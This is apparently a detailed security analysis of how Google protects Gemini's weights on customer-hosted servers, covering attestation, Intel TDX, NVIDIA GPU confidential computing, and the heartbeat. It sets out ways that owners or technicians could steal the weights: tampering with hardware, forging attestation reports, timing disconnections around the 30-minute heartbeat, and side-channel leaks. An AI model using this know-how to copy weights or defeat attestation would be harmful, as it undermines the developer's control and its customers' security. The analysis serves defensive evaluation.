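People who only use Gemini would gain the least from being dishonest. An application operator can send the model questions and collect the answers, perhaps to train a cheaper imitation, but this works on any AI service and doesn't reveal the weights. To get more than answers, the operator would need a bug in the software that answers the requests.

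An administrator of the host's software could have the hypervisor copy the weights out of memory without opening the server. The infrastructure operator administers that software at an air-gapped site, but Google's staff administer it on a connected server, so a customer there would first have to break into the host.

The connected customer might do this through the management controller, a small separate computer inside the server that lets an administrator remotely restart the server, change its settings or start a different operating system. Dell's version is called iDRAC. The customer knows the login before Google's technician arrives, because Google asks the customer to enter it in a program that tests the hardware. Google has not said publicly whether the technician changes the password afterward. If attestation works, Google should detect altered software and withhold the key, but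 if somebody could forge the attestation report, the customer might receive the key on a machine with the protection switched off.

A repair technician has a legitimate reason to open the server, but little time. In an hour, a dishonest technician could take away a drive, replace a part with a doctored one, or attach a small device that records signals. The last two are probably useful only if the technician can come back or has an accomplice in the building. A customer can reduce the risk by watching the repair and checking the new parts, but this doesn't protect Google if the customer is working with the technician.

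The owner of a connected server has an excuse for interrupting it and time to tamper with the hardware. The owner can work on it alone, and can buy a second server of the same model to practice on. With the right equipment, the owner could try to record the data passing between the processors and their memory, or to extract the secret keys that the chips use to sign attestation reports. Researchers have carried out attacks of this kind on other servers in laboratories. Google could refuse to restart Gemini after a suspicious interruption, but it could not take back weights that the owner had already copied.

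A customer who operates an air-gapped site has the same opportunities, and can also practice on the server that runs Gemini without Google noticing a missed heartbeat, because the site doesn't send any. If Google or a partner operates the site, the customer first has to get past the operator's staff.

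## Installing a connected server and keeping it attested

Google has published step-by-step instructions for installing a connected server. The customer buys the machine, opens an account with Intel, sends Google a set of identifiers, runs a test program, hosts a visit from a Google technician and deploys a model. Google wrote them for IT staff who want a working system, so it explains what to do at each step but rarely how the step protects the model's weights.

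### Buying the exact machine

The customer has to order a Dell PowerEdge XE9680 with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ processors, eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and 2 TB of DDR5 system memory. Google Cloud lists more than 40 Dell order items for this server, including the power cords. This fixed configuration probably makes attestation easier to manage, because Google has only one combination of processors, GPUs and firmware to test and approve.

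Some of the items are for security. One is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and can record which software the machine started. Google Cloud says the TPM in ordinary GDC connected servers generates and stores the encryption keys for all data on the machine, but Google has not confirmed that it does the same in the Gemini server. Another is Dell's Secured Component Verification, an option in which Dell signs a record of the server's parts at the factory so that the buyer can later check whether anyone has swapped one.

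Such a record would be useful to Google because the server sits in the customer's building before anyone from Google sees it, and a dishonest customer could install a tampered part in that time. Google has not said publicly whether it checks Dell's record. The check would miss a recording device that someone attached without replacing a part.

All of this describes a Hopper machine. For Blackwell, Google would have to certify a different server as well as different GPUs. NVIDIA's list of certified systems pairs the XE9680 with H100 and H200 boards, and the Blackwell B200 with two other Dell models, the XE9680L and the XE9780. Google is not known to have published a parts list for any Blackwell server, although Sambi has announced the preview. A customer offered a Blackwell server should ask which of the later steps change.

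### Intel's certificates, and why Google names both SGX and TDX

Next, the customer creates an account with Intel, subscribes to its Provisioning Certification Service and gives Google the subscription's API keys, which are passwords that let a program use an online service.

Google Cloud calls this step getting an "Intel TDX remote attestation API key", but the subscription is for a service named after Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's older form of TEE. The documentation's front page also mentions only SGX. SGX shields only a small part of a program, called an enclave, so Gemini's virtual machines use TDX instead.

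Intel built TDX attestation on top of SGX. The processor first produces a report on the virtual machine, but only that processor can check the report. A small Intel enclave running under SGX on the server checks the report and signs it with its own key, so that a remote party can verify it too. Intel's certification service then supplies a certificate showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine Intel processor. Intel kept the service's old name, and one subscription covers both SGX and TDX.

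This step matters for the weights because it provides the link back to the manufacturer that attestation depends on. The API keys are not very sensitive, because a thief could use them to request certificates but not to sign a report or decrypt the model.

A certificate identifies a processor as genuine and shows how up to date its security fixes are. It doesn't show who owns the processor or what else is in the server, and it can be trusted only if nobody has extracted the signing key. It also covers only the main processors, and the installation instructions don't mention attestation of the GPUs, where most of the weights are while Gemini is running.

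### Identifying the server and its drives

The customer also sends Google the server's service tag (Dell's serial number) and an identifier called a PSID for each drive except the two that hold the operating system.

A PSID is a long code on the label of a self-encrypting drive. Anyone who has it can reset the drive to its factory state, which destroys the encryption key and makes the data permanently unreadable. The code doesn't help anyone read the drive. Google Cloud does not explain why it asks for the PSIDs, but it may need them to wipe the drives during installation and set up its own encryption. In principle Google could also use them to erase a drive remotely, unless the customer has already removed it from the server.

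The parts list includes a license that lets the server fetch its drive keys from a separate key server. This could be a good way to protect a stored copy of Gemini, but only if the customer doesn't run the key server. Google has not published whether it uses this feature or who runs the key server.

The identifiers help Google keep track of its servers, but they are weak protection by themselves because a customer could read the service tag off one server and report it for another. To tie Gemini to one machine, Google would need to check an identity stored inside the processor or the TPM before it releases the decryption key. Google may do this, since Intel's certificates are specific to a processor, but it has not published its rule for releasing the key.

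### The test program and the technician

The customer has to test the hardware before Google sends anyone. The customer boots the server into Ubuntu Linux, loads a Google-supplied program, and runs it with full administrator rights and the login for the management controller. Within 15 minutes the program produces a report and a data file describing the hardware, and the customer sends both to Google.

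This catches honest mistakes, such as the wrong network card, before a technician travels to the site. It's a poor defense against a dishonest customer, who controls the operating system during the test and could edit the file before sending it. Google could prevent this with a signature from the TPM, but Google Cloud doesn't mention one. The customer could also pass the test honestly and change the server afterward.

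The technician then replaces Ubuntu with Google's software. This is the only documented occasion when someone from Google sees the machine, so it would be a good time to look inside for hardware that doesn't belong there, but Google has not published what the technician inspects. The customer supplies the laptop for the installation and connects it to the management controller. If attestation works as intended, a compromised laptop shouldn't matter much, because the server's report would reveal altered software.

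After the visit, the management controller stays connected to a separate switch on the customer's network. Once the installation is finished, the customer may close the path between the controller and the server's main network ports. Closing it is worthwhile because it makes it harder for an intruder on one side to reach the other.

### Deploying the model

The customer can now create an endpoint, the local address where applications send their requests. Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* gives one command to create the endpoint and another to set which model it runs. These commands go through Google's cloud, and during the public preview only the us-west2 region, in Los Angeles, supports them. A customer with a server in Germany would therefore manage it through Los Angeles.

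The customer never handles the model file. The command contains only the model's name, and Google documents no command for exporting the weights, so even an administrator with every official permission has no ordinary way to get them.

Google has published little about how the weights reach the server. It tells customers to let "model downloads" through the firewall, so the weights probably arrive over the internet, possibly after the technician has left. Google has not documented how it encrypts the weights or published its rule for releasing the key.

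Applications then need a credential to use the endpoint, either a token that is valid for 12 hours or an API key that can last 366 days. These credentials protect access to Gemini, not the weights. Google's sample commands for sending a request skip the check of the server's certificate. A customer who copied them into a real application might not notice if somebody on the local network impersonated the Gemini server and collected the prompts.

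In a full confidential computing setup, the data owner also checks an attestation report before sending anything. Google's instructions don't include this step, so a hospital has to trust that Google checked the report.

To remove Gemini, the customer undeploys the model and deletes the endpoint, the credentials and the services behind them. None of the documented steps wipes the drives. Unless the customer manages the keys, an ordinary GDC connected server makes its old data unreadable at each cold start by creating a new storage key and setting up the encrypted storage from scratch. Google has not said that the Gemini server does this too. If it does, a drive that the customer kept after a repair would be of little use to a thief.

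### What the 30-minute heartbeat limits

Once Gemini is running, the 30-minute limit on a missing attestation heartbeat applies. This is much shorter than the limit for ordinary programs on GDC connected, which keep running for up to seven days without a connection, according to Google Cloud's *Survivability mode*.

Thirty minutes is still enough time to copy the weights if the owner disconnects the server from the internet and has found a way to read them. Google does not publish the size of its models, but the GPUs' memory sets an upper limit on how much a thief could find there. Each H200 has 141 GB, so the eight hold 1,128 GB, or 9,024 gigabits. The weights must take up less than this, because the GPUs also need memory for the requests they are processing. One of the server's 100-gigabit-per-second network links could copy the entire contents of GPU memory in about 90 seconds, or almost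 20 times in half an hour.

A shorter limit wouldn't solve this, because the link could move two-thirds of the total in even one minute. The owner also doesn't need to disconnect the server, since copying data to another machine in the building doesn't interrupt the heartbeat. An intruder on the internet would need about 25 hours to move the full amount at 100 megabits per second, the minimum upload speed that Google requires, but the connection and the heartbeat would keep working throughout.

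The heartbeat therefore limits how long a cut-off server keeps running. Only encryption and isolation can stop somebody from copying the weights.

The heartbeat is still a useful control for Google. A customer whose contract has ended can't keep using Gemini by unplugging the network cable. If Intel announces a serious flaw in its processors, Google could refuse to approve servers that lack the fix, and they would stop within half an hour. This assumes that each heartbeat includes a fresh attestation report, not just a signal that the server is online. Google Cloud describes the heartbeat as part of remote attestation but doesn't specify what each one contains or how often the server sends it.

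The word "consecutive" in Google's rule could also allow repeated disconnections. If one successful heartbeat resets the clock, an owner could keep a server offline for 29 minutes, reconnect it briefly and repeat the cycle without Gemini ever shutting down.

The security of the shutdown also depends on which program carries it out. If the program is part of the host's software, an attacker who has taken over the host could remove it. A program inside the confidential virtual machine would be harder to tamper with, but an attacker who controlled the hypervisor could pause the virtual machine before the time was up. The program then couldn't carry out the shutdown, so the weights would probably stay in the protected memory for as long as the server had power. The attacker still couldn't read them without breaking the protection, but would have more time to try. Google has not published how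 it handles this case.

### What the server contacts

The server needs a constant internet connection with a download speed of at least 1 gigabit per second. The table shows the connections that Google Cloud tells customers to allow through their firewall. All of them start from the server's side.

| Purpose | Destination | Port | What is known about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First start ("bootstrap") | Google | TCP 80 | Not documented; this port normally carries unencrypted traffic |
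| Management, attestation, recitation check, model downloads | Google | TCP 443 | Purposes documented, contents not |
| More management traffic | Google | TCP 444, UDP 443 | Contents not documented |
| Looking up internet names | Google | TCP and UDP 53 | The names that the server looks up |
| Setting the clock | Google | UDP 123 | Requests for the time |
| Intel TDX remote attestation | An address labeled only with this purpose | TCP 443 | Not documented; probably requests for certificates |

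Google Cloud says that traffic between ordinary GDC connected servers and Google is encrypted, with a separate certificate for each machine. If this also holds for the Gemini server, an eavesdropper on the customer's network could see how much data passes but not read it. The encryption might not protect a model download from somebody who controls the server, however. If the encrypted connection ends in the host's software, the weights need a second layer of encryption that only the confidential virtual machine can remove. Google probably has such a layer, since confidential computing would make little sense without one, but it has not described it.

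#### The recitation check

The "recitation check" is the most surprising entry. Google uses "recitation" to mean output that may repeat text from the model's training data. Martin_Phee reported in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Gemini had begun to break off its answers about documents from the US Food and Drug Administration's website, after processing 3,000 files without trouble the day before. A reply explained that this happens when an answer may resemble copyrighted text. In June 2026 another developer, Daniel, had similar trouble with legal documents and asked whether including long passages in the prompt made it more likely. Both were using Gemini in Google's cloud, where the answers are already on Google's computers.

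On a customer's own server, the check is harder to reconcile with the promise that customers "retain all of your data" on their premises. To compare an answer with Google's collection of texts, the server might send Google the whole answer or only short fingerprints of its sentences, or it might download a list and compare locally. Google has not documented which method it uses, and the difference matters to a hospital whose answers quote patient records.

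A cautious customer can't easily block the check. Google lists it in the same firewall entry as attestation, so a rule based only on addresses and ports could also shut down Gemini. The customer should ask Google to state in writing exactly what the server sends to this service.

#### Usage data

According to Google Cloud's description of logs and metrics, the server's logging is always on, and customers view the results in Google's cloud console. The metrics include the number of successful requests, different users, and input and output tokens, as well as response times and each GPU's temperature, power use and errors.

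None of the listed metrics contains the text of a prompt or an answer. Google does not list the contents of the log entries, though, so they might include some of that text. The counts of users and tokens may also be sensitive, because somebody with access to the console could use them to see when an intelligence agency suddenly became busy.

The metrics pose little risk to the weights and might even help protect them. A sudden jump in output tokens could mean that somebody was collecting answers to train a model to imitate Gemini. Google has not said that it watches for this.

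### Failures and how they show

The table lists the failures for which Google has published some guidance. The signs of a lost connection come from the documentation for ordinary GDC connected servers. They probably apply to the Gemini server too, because it runs on the same underlying software.

| Failure | What the customer notices | Documented remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost internet connection | An email, an automatic support case and the status "DISCONNECTED"; after 30 minutes Gemini stops | Restore the connection |
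| Failed attestation | No published error message | Contact Google |
| Wrong hardware | Probably an error in the test report; the software does not run on other configurations | Match the parts list |
| Failed deployment | Deploying the model fails from time to time (a known problem of the 2025 preview) | Contact Google |
| Expired service account key (after 14 days in the 2025 preview) | The application can't get new access credentials | Create a new key |

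A lost connection is the easiest to recognize, but it leaves Google with less information about what happened on the server. After an outage, ordinary GDC connected servers send Google at most four hours of logs from the customer's programs and 22 hours of system metrics. If somebody disconnected a server for a weekend and opened it, Google might never get a full record.

Failed attestation is harder to interpret, because the cause could be an attack, an invalid Intel subscription, a firewall that blocks Intel's address, or outdated firmware. The published instructions don't explain how to tell these apart, so the customer has to call Google. Google Cloud describes what happens when the heartbeat is interrupted, but not whether a server that stays online and sends a bad report gets the same 30 minutes or has to stop at once. Stopping at once would be safer for the weights, because a bad report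 is much stronger evidence of tampering than a broken internet connection.

Google has also not explained how the software recognizes the wrong hardware after installation, which could matter after an ordinary repair. A replacement drive has a new PSID, and a new processor needs a new certificate from Intel, so the customer presumably has to report such changes to Google. Google has published no procedure for this. Approving changed parts too readily could let a dishonest owner present tampering as a repair, while being too strict could cause a hospital to lose Gemini because a technician fitted a slightly different part.

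## What the Blackwell GPU protects while Gemini is running

After a server passes attestation, the weights move from its drives to its GPUs. On Blackwell, NVIDIA's design encrypts them on every connection along the way. They are most likely unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, which is protected instead by rules on which parts of the machine can access it. The table shows the weights' path through the server.

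| Where the weights are | On Hopper | On Blackwell | Who can read them there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | Encrypted by the drives, and probably again by Google | Probably the same | Whoever holds the keys |
| The confidential virtual machine's memory | Encrypted by Intel TDX | Same | Software inside the virtual machine |
| Link from processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | The virtual machine and the GPU |
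| GPU memory | Access-controlled, not encrypted | Access-controlled, probably not encrypted | The GPU's computing units and NVIDIA's firmware |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | On Hopper, also someone who taps the links |

### From the drives to the GPU

The first step depends on Google more than on NVIDIA. The weights presumably sit on the drives as an encrypted file, and the confidential virtual machine needs a key to open it. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the Athens security company CENSUS, compares two ways to supply such a key. An outside key service can release it after checking an attestation report. The service can later refuse to release it again, but a server that can't reach the service can't open its files. The virtual machine can instead create the key itself and lock it so that only the same approved software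 can recover it. This works without a network, but nobody outside can revoke the key. The key service would suit a connected server better, because Google could use it to cut off a customer. Google has not said which method it uses.

Once the virtual machine opens the file, Intel TDX keeps the weights encrypted in the server's memory modules, and they are readable only inside the processor.

TDX also stops outside devices from reading this memory, and that includes the GPU. NVIDIA gets around this with a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary, unprotected memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how it works:

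1. When the virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside it agrees on secret keys with the GPU, using an exchange that an eavesdropper can't reconstruct.
2. The driver encrypts a block of weights and puts it in the bounce buffer. An administrator of the host can copy the block but can't read it.
3. The GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has changed it, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory.

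Each side also keeps a counter that affects how it encrypts or decrypts the next block, so the same block sent twice looks different each time. If an attacker resends an old block, the check fails because the GPU's counter has moved on.

This is the encrypted path that Dell advertised, and some independent evidence suggests that it works on Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the encryption library in a confidential virtual machine received 17,505 decryption calls, covering about 9.1 GB, while about 8.9 GB of data came back from a GPU. Practically all of the data must therefore have been encrypted. The paper is about speed, and the weights travel to the GPU rather than from it, but it would be strange for NVIDIA to protect only one direction.

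Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that NVIDIA's software automatically replaces an encryption key before overuse weakens it. But NVIDIA (2025) stated in release notes from the same month that it did not yet support key replacement on Blackwell. Without key replacement, an attacker who records traffic for months would have much more data encrypted under one key. This probably matters more for prompts than for weights, which cross the link mainly when the model loads.

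#### The direct route that Blackwell promises

Blackwell also has hardware for transferring data without a bounce buffer. Under a standard called TDISP, the virtual machine checks the GPU before letting it read the virtual machine's private memory, and the link between them encrypts the traffic.

The weights are encrypted either way, so the main gain is speed, but there is also a security benefit. With bounce buffers, programmers have to decide which data to encrypt, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that this increases the risk of missing some that should be encrypted.

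NVIDIA has been inconsistent about whether the direct route is ready. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as an option for Blackwell if the processor, firmware and driver all support it, but later in the same paper place it "in the future". Gu and colleagues found in the release notes for a later driver, version 590, that both GPU generations still used only bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid used version 595 and wrote in June 2026 that the necessary support was not yet shipping for their B200 server. Buyers should assume that a Blackwell server uses bounce buffers unless Google or NVIDIA tells them otherwise.

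### Is GPU memory encrypted?

The B200 and B300 keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU's processor. When confidential computing is on, most of this memory belongs to a protected region. A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the region, and the GPU encrypts data that it copies out to unprotected memory. A computing unit that has started to use the protected region can't access memory outside it, so a faulty program can't write the weights directly to unprotected memory.

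These protections control access to the memory but don't encrypt it, so somebody who got around the firewall could read the weights without a key.

The published statements conflict:

- Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be "in plaintext within the GPU's device memory" while the GPU works on them. They give this as background and did not measure it.
- Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the GPU decrypting data as it enters the protected region. However, they also mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could suggest that the memory is encrypted.
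- Asad and Grunseid include GPU memory among the places where the weights stay encrypted. They did not test this either, and GPU memory is missing from their own list of the encrypted connections that cost time.

The best clue is in NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, which cover the B200 and another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000. NVIDIA states that traffic between the RTX PRO 6000 and its external memory is encrypted, but doesn't say this about the B200. The difference makes sense because the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are on the circuit board, where somebody could attach probes to the wires. The B200's HBM is inside the GPU package, and opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

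The B200's memory is therefore probably not encrypted. The same is probably true of the B300, which uses the same kind of memory. Until NVIDIA settles the question in its documentation, it is safer to assume that anyone who gets past the firewall or into the package can read the weights.

#### What the GPU's firmware can reach

The GPU contains several small processors that run NVIDIA's firmware. One of them, the GPU System Processor, handles requests from the driver. According to Gu and colleagues, it can take data from the protected region, encrypt it and copy it out to the virtual machine. Its firmware must therefore be able to read the region, including the model's weights.

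The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which makes it hard for a customer to install a malicious version. But the firmware is mostly closed-source, so outsiders can't inspect it for bugs. A serious bug could expose the weights without anybody opening the server. Google has to trust NVIDIA for the GPU, much as it trusts Intel for the main processor.

The server's management controller should be less of a danger. NVIDIA's design lets the controller get only basic health information from a confidential GPU, and disables the port that engineers use for debugging.

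An administrator could also try to turn off the GPU's protection. The change takes effect only after the GPU resets, and the reset deletes the keys and wipes the memory before the host can read it. The administrator would then have an unprotected GPU without any weights, and would have to get past attestation to load them again.

### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

A large model may not fit into one GPU's memory, so operators split it across several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links called NVLink. Blackwell's biggest improvement over Hopper is in protecting this data.

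Hopper's only mode for using several GPUs in a confidential virtual machine is Protected PCIe. It assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to the same virtual machine. It encrypts the path from the main processor to the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted. When NVIDIA announced the mode's general availability, it said it had dropped NVLink encryption to improve performance.

An administrator who controls only the host's software gains little from this, because the virtual machine controls the switches and attestation covers them. But someone who managed to tap the links could read the traffic.

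The traffic between GPUs usually contains intermediate results rather than weights, because each GPU keeps its own share of the weights. An attacker could still learn something about customers' prompts from these results. With enough of them, the attacker might also work out parts of the weights, because the results include the inputs and outputs of some of the model's layers. This would be much harder than copying a file. Some software also loads weights onto one GPU and then passes them to the others, which would send the weights themselves across the links. Google has not published how it loads Gemini.

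This matters for the connected server that Google has documented, which has eight Hopper H200 GPUs. If Gemini runs across several of them in one confidential virtual machine, the traffic between them is presumably unencrypted, though Google does not mention this.

Blackwell has encryption hardware in its NVLink connections. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, encrypted links run nearly as fast as unencrypted ones. In 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* confirmed the feature for the HGX B200 and HGX B300, with up to eight GPUs.

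The software arrived later than the chips. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described eight Blackwell GPUs sharing one confidential virtual machine, but according to that month's release notes, NVIDIA allowed only one B200 per virtual machine and called the limit temporary. The *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's confidential container software later included the B200 with several GPUs, and version 1.1.0 added the B300.

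Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash arrived at the first air-gapped sites in August 2025. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory. If either model needed more than that, Google had to use software that NVIDIA had not yet released, run the model on Hopper with unencrypted links, or do without the full GPU protection. Google has not said how large the models are or how it set up these sites, so we can't tell whether the memory limit affected them. A customer with an early B200 system may want to ask whether it now has the newer software.

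The table shows which features NVIDIA has confirmed for each system.

| Feature | H100 and H200 | HGX B200 | HGX B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted link from processor to GPU | Yes, with a bounce buffer | Yes, with a bounce buffer | Yes for Blackwell in general |
| Several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | Yes, all eight together | Yes, but only one in August 2025 | Yes, up to eight |
| Encrypted traffic between GPUs | No | Yes | Yes |
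| Direct route without a bounce buffer | No | In the hardware; no working support known by June 2026 | No specific statement known |
| Encrypted GPU memory | No, according to Gu and colleagues | No clear statement known | No clear statement known |

### Attesting the GPU together with the processor

These protections help only if they are on, so Google needs proof of the GPU's state before it releases the weights. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory and certifies the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret key with fingerprints of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports.

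A report contains up to 64 fingerprints of firmware and settings. The verifier checks the report's signature, queries NVIDIA to see whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's reference values. If all three checks pass, the software in the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready, and the GPU then accepts work.

On its own, a GPU report shows that a genuine GPU with the right settings exists, but not that it is the one about to receive the weights. A dishonest owner with two GPUs, one with protection on and one with it off, could try to show Google a report from the first while loading Gemini onto the second.

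The software in the virtual machine could also skip the check, because NVIDIA lets users mark a GPU as ready by hand. Google therefore has to verify the virtual machine first through the processor's attestation, and know that the software in it will check the GPU properly.

#### How CENSUS connected the two reports

CENSUS built such a chain in April 2025 on a machine in Google's public cloud, with Intel TDX and an H100. Google was offering this combination as a private preview, and Intel's ready-made service for checking both parts together did not work there yet. CENSUS therefore linked the two checks itself:

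1. The user sends the virtual machine a random number. The virtual machine creates a new certificate and puts the random number and the certificate's fingerprint into the processor's report.
2. The user checks this report against known good values. The user now knows that the certificate belongs to the approved virtual machine.
3. The user opens an encrypted connection with that certificate and asks for the GPU check. The virtual machine confirms that the GPU's protection is on and that it isn't in the mode for developers, and then obtains a signed result from NVIDIA's online service.
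4. The user checks that result and sends the confidential program or data over the same connection.

The attestation worked as expected, but CENSUS found a gap that affects the weights. The GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A tampered driver could interfere with the key exchange or encryption while the GPU's report still looked valid. The processor's attestation has to cover the driver, for example by including a fingerprint of the virtual machine's whole system disk.

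CENSUS also tried to rebuild some of the trusted software from source code and compare the fingerprints. This worked for the Intel enclave that signs the processor's reports, but not for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines, because Intel offered no way for outsiders to reproduce it. Google provided a tool for checking the virtual machine's firmware, but not the firmware's source code. Intel could also, in theory, sign a false processor report that would pass every check. Attestation can't protect Google against this, though CENSUS considered it unlikely.

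Google is in a better position than an ordinary cloud customer because it has the source code for its own firmware. The study is still the closest public test of the documented connected server's combination of TDX and Hopper GPUs. But CENSUS examined a machine in Google's own data center and investigated whether attestation can be verified, rather than trying to steal anything.

#### Does Google check the GPU?

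NVIDIA now describes checking the GPU and processor together as the normal procedure. Its attestation service verifies the GPU's report and the processor's measurements before the virtual machine receives secrets "such as model decryption keys". Google would need this combined check for Gemini. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at startup, so Google's repeated attestation heartbeat goes further, at least for the parts of the server it covers.

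It is unknown whether attestation covers the GPUs. Google's installation instructions don't mention GPU attestation, and the list of required internet connections doesn't include NVIDIA's attestation service. Google could collect the GPU reports over its own connection, or let the virtual machine check them locally. It would be surprising if Google left them out, but a buyer or regulator should ask for confirmation.

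### What leaks around the encryption

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its design but keeps most of the details secret. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed what they could of the design. They released their study in July 2025 and later revised it for a 2026 conference.

Part of NVIDIA's driver is open source, so the researchers added code to record what the driver sent to the GPU. For the closed parts, they replaced the encryption library that NVIDIA's software uses with a version that logged each call. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which are more detailed than its overviews but deliberately vague. They found 44 separate keys protecting the different kinds of traffic, which matches CENSUS's count of active keys.

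They also simulated an attacker on the host who tries to read the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Their program made more than four million reads. About 8% returned a value with protection off, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. The firewall therefore hides nearly everything, but NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining locations contain.

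The paper's main experiments examined six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. The last column of the table is an inference from their results.

| Path | What an attacker on the host could see or change | Consequence for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The commands are encrypted, but their status and position in the queue are readable. Changing the position might repeat, reorder or skip commands. | No direct leak |
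| Data transfers through that processor | Timing reveals whether a transfer is small or large | No direct leak |
| Reports of memory errors | One pointer shows when an error occurs | Very little |
| Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | Part of one command queue is unprotected, but the GPU checks signatures on the commands | No direct leak |
| Wiping of GPU memory | Wipe commands are readable but signed. The signal that wiping has finished is unprotected. | A false signal might hide an incomplete wipe |
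| CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations | Unknown, because the software is closed | The weights take this path |

Gu and colleagues did not extract weights or any other readable user data. They mostly learned about the GPU's activity, such as which kind of command was running. The ability to skip or repeat commands is more worrying because it could make the GPU behave in ways its designers didn't expect, but the researchers did not turn it into an attack on a model.

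The last row of the table makes this less reassuring. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the keys it needs for encrypted transfers and inferred that it must use them for weights. They could not trace the weights through the closed software, and they marked both the confidentiality and the integrity of this path as unknown. Asad and Grunseid counted decryption calls on a B200, which fills a small part of this gap.

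Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security response team. They recommended encrypting the queue information as well as the commands, and making transfer times less revealing. NVIDIA is not known to have published a response or a list of fixes.

All of these experiments used a single H100 with AMD processors, so they didn't cover Blackwell, Intel TDX, or traffic between GPUs. No one is known to have repeated them on Blackwell. Some of the leaks may well remain there, because Blackwell still uses bounce buffers and the same family of drivers, though NVIDIA may have fixed some without announcing it. Repeating the experiments on a B200 would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

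### The cost in speed

Google and its customers would have a reason to switch off confidential computing if it made Gemini much slower. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX for the company Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing that the technology is practical. Their server resembles a Blackwell server for Gemini more closely than the hardware used by Gu and colleagues or CENSUS.

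They ran each model twice on the same machine with the same disks, once with protection on and once with it off. They tested open models from Qwen, MiniMax and NVIDIA, the largest with 397 billion weights. The table shows the drop in throughput, the amount of text produced per second, with protection on. The last row instead shows the extra time per training step.

| Setup | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
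| One GPU, well-tuned software, Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% in most tests |
| Four GPUs, long answers, MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, short answers, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 14% |
| One GPU, standard software, Qwen3-8B | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | About 10 to 13% in the better configurations |

The delays vary just as much. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on standard software, the wait for the first piece of text rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each further piece rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. For a larger NVIDIA model in a better configuration, the wait for the first piece rose only from 1,421 to 1,454 milliseconds.

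The slowdown has two main causes. Each instruction from the main processor to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when the software sends many small instructions. Encryption also reduces the capacity of the links between GPUs by 11 to 18%. Loading the weights is much slower too, but this happens only when the model starts. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, filling one GPU's 183 GB of memory would take about 52 seconds instead of less than 4.

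NVIDIA's own test on the B300 gave similar results. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the losses in its table range from 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the input.

Google writes its own software for Gemini and can tune it, so the protection probably reduces performance by a few percent. That removes one reason to leave it off. The benchmark also shows that eight B200s can run together with TDX and encrypted links, but it does not show that the protection works against an attacker. Asad and Grunseid write that their study "does not audit any security property" and takes the guarantee "as given".

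### Why the server uses NVIDIA GPUs

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses them for Gemini in its data centers. In late 2025, TPUs still lacked an equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential computing, so if Google had put them in customers' buildings, it would have had no comparable way to protect the weights from whoever operated the server. NVIDIA's systems were also already on sale from Dell and other manufacturers.

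All the servers Google has named for Gemini on GDC use NVIDIA GPUs, so the safety of the weights on those servers depends on NVIDIA's design.

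## Running and updating Gemini without a connection

Google's attestation heartbeat needs a connection, so an air-gapped site needs another mechanism to authorize the server to decrypt the weights. The server needs authorization again after every restart, because the decrypted copy is lost when the power goes off. The mechanism must be inside the building, within reach of the people Google wants to guard against.

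Google has published a lot about air-gapped GDC but very little about running Gemini on it. In June 2026, ten months after Gemini became generally available there, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* listed only two models for air-gapped GDC, both of which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. In November, Google Cloud said the AI services there included models that "generate content", but it didn't mention Gemini or attestation. Google may give operators more detailed manuals, but readers of the public documents can only infer how much of what they say about the platform applies to Gemini.

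### How the weights could arrive

Customers carry GDC's software into an air-gapped site on a portable drive. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* shows in detail how this works for the portable version of GDC:

1. An administrator downloads a small script and its digital signature from Google, and checks the signature with a public key printed in the instructions.
2. The script fetches the update. The package includes a list of the software's components, and its main files have signatures of their own.
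3. The administrator copies everything to a USB drive, takes it to a machine inside the isolated environment and checks the script's signature again.
4. A single command loads the software into a local store and then upgrades the management software, operating systems, network switch and storage in turn.

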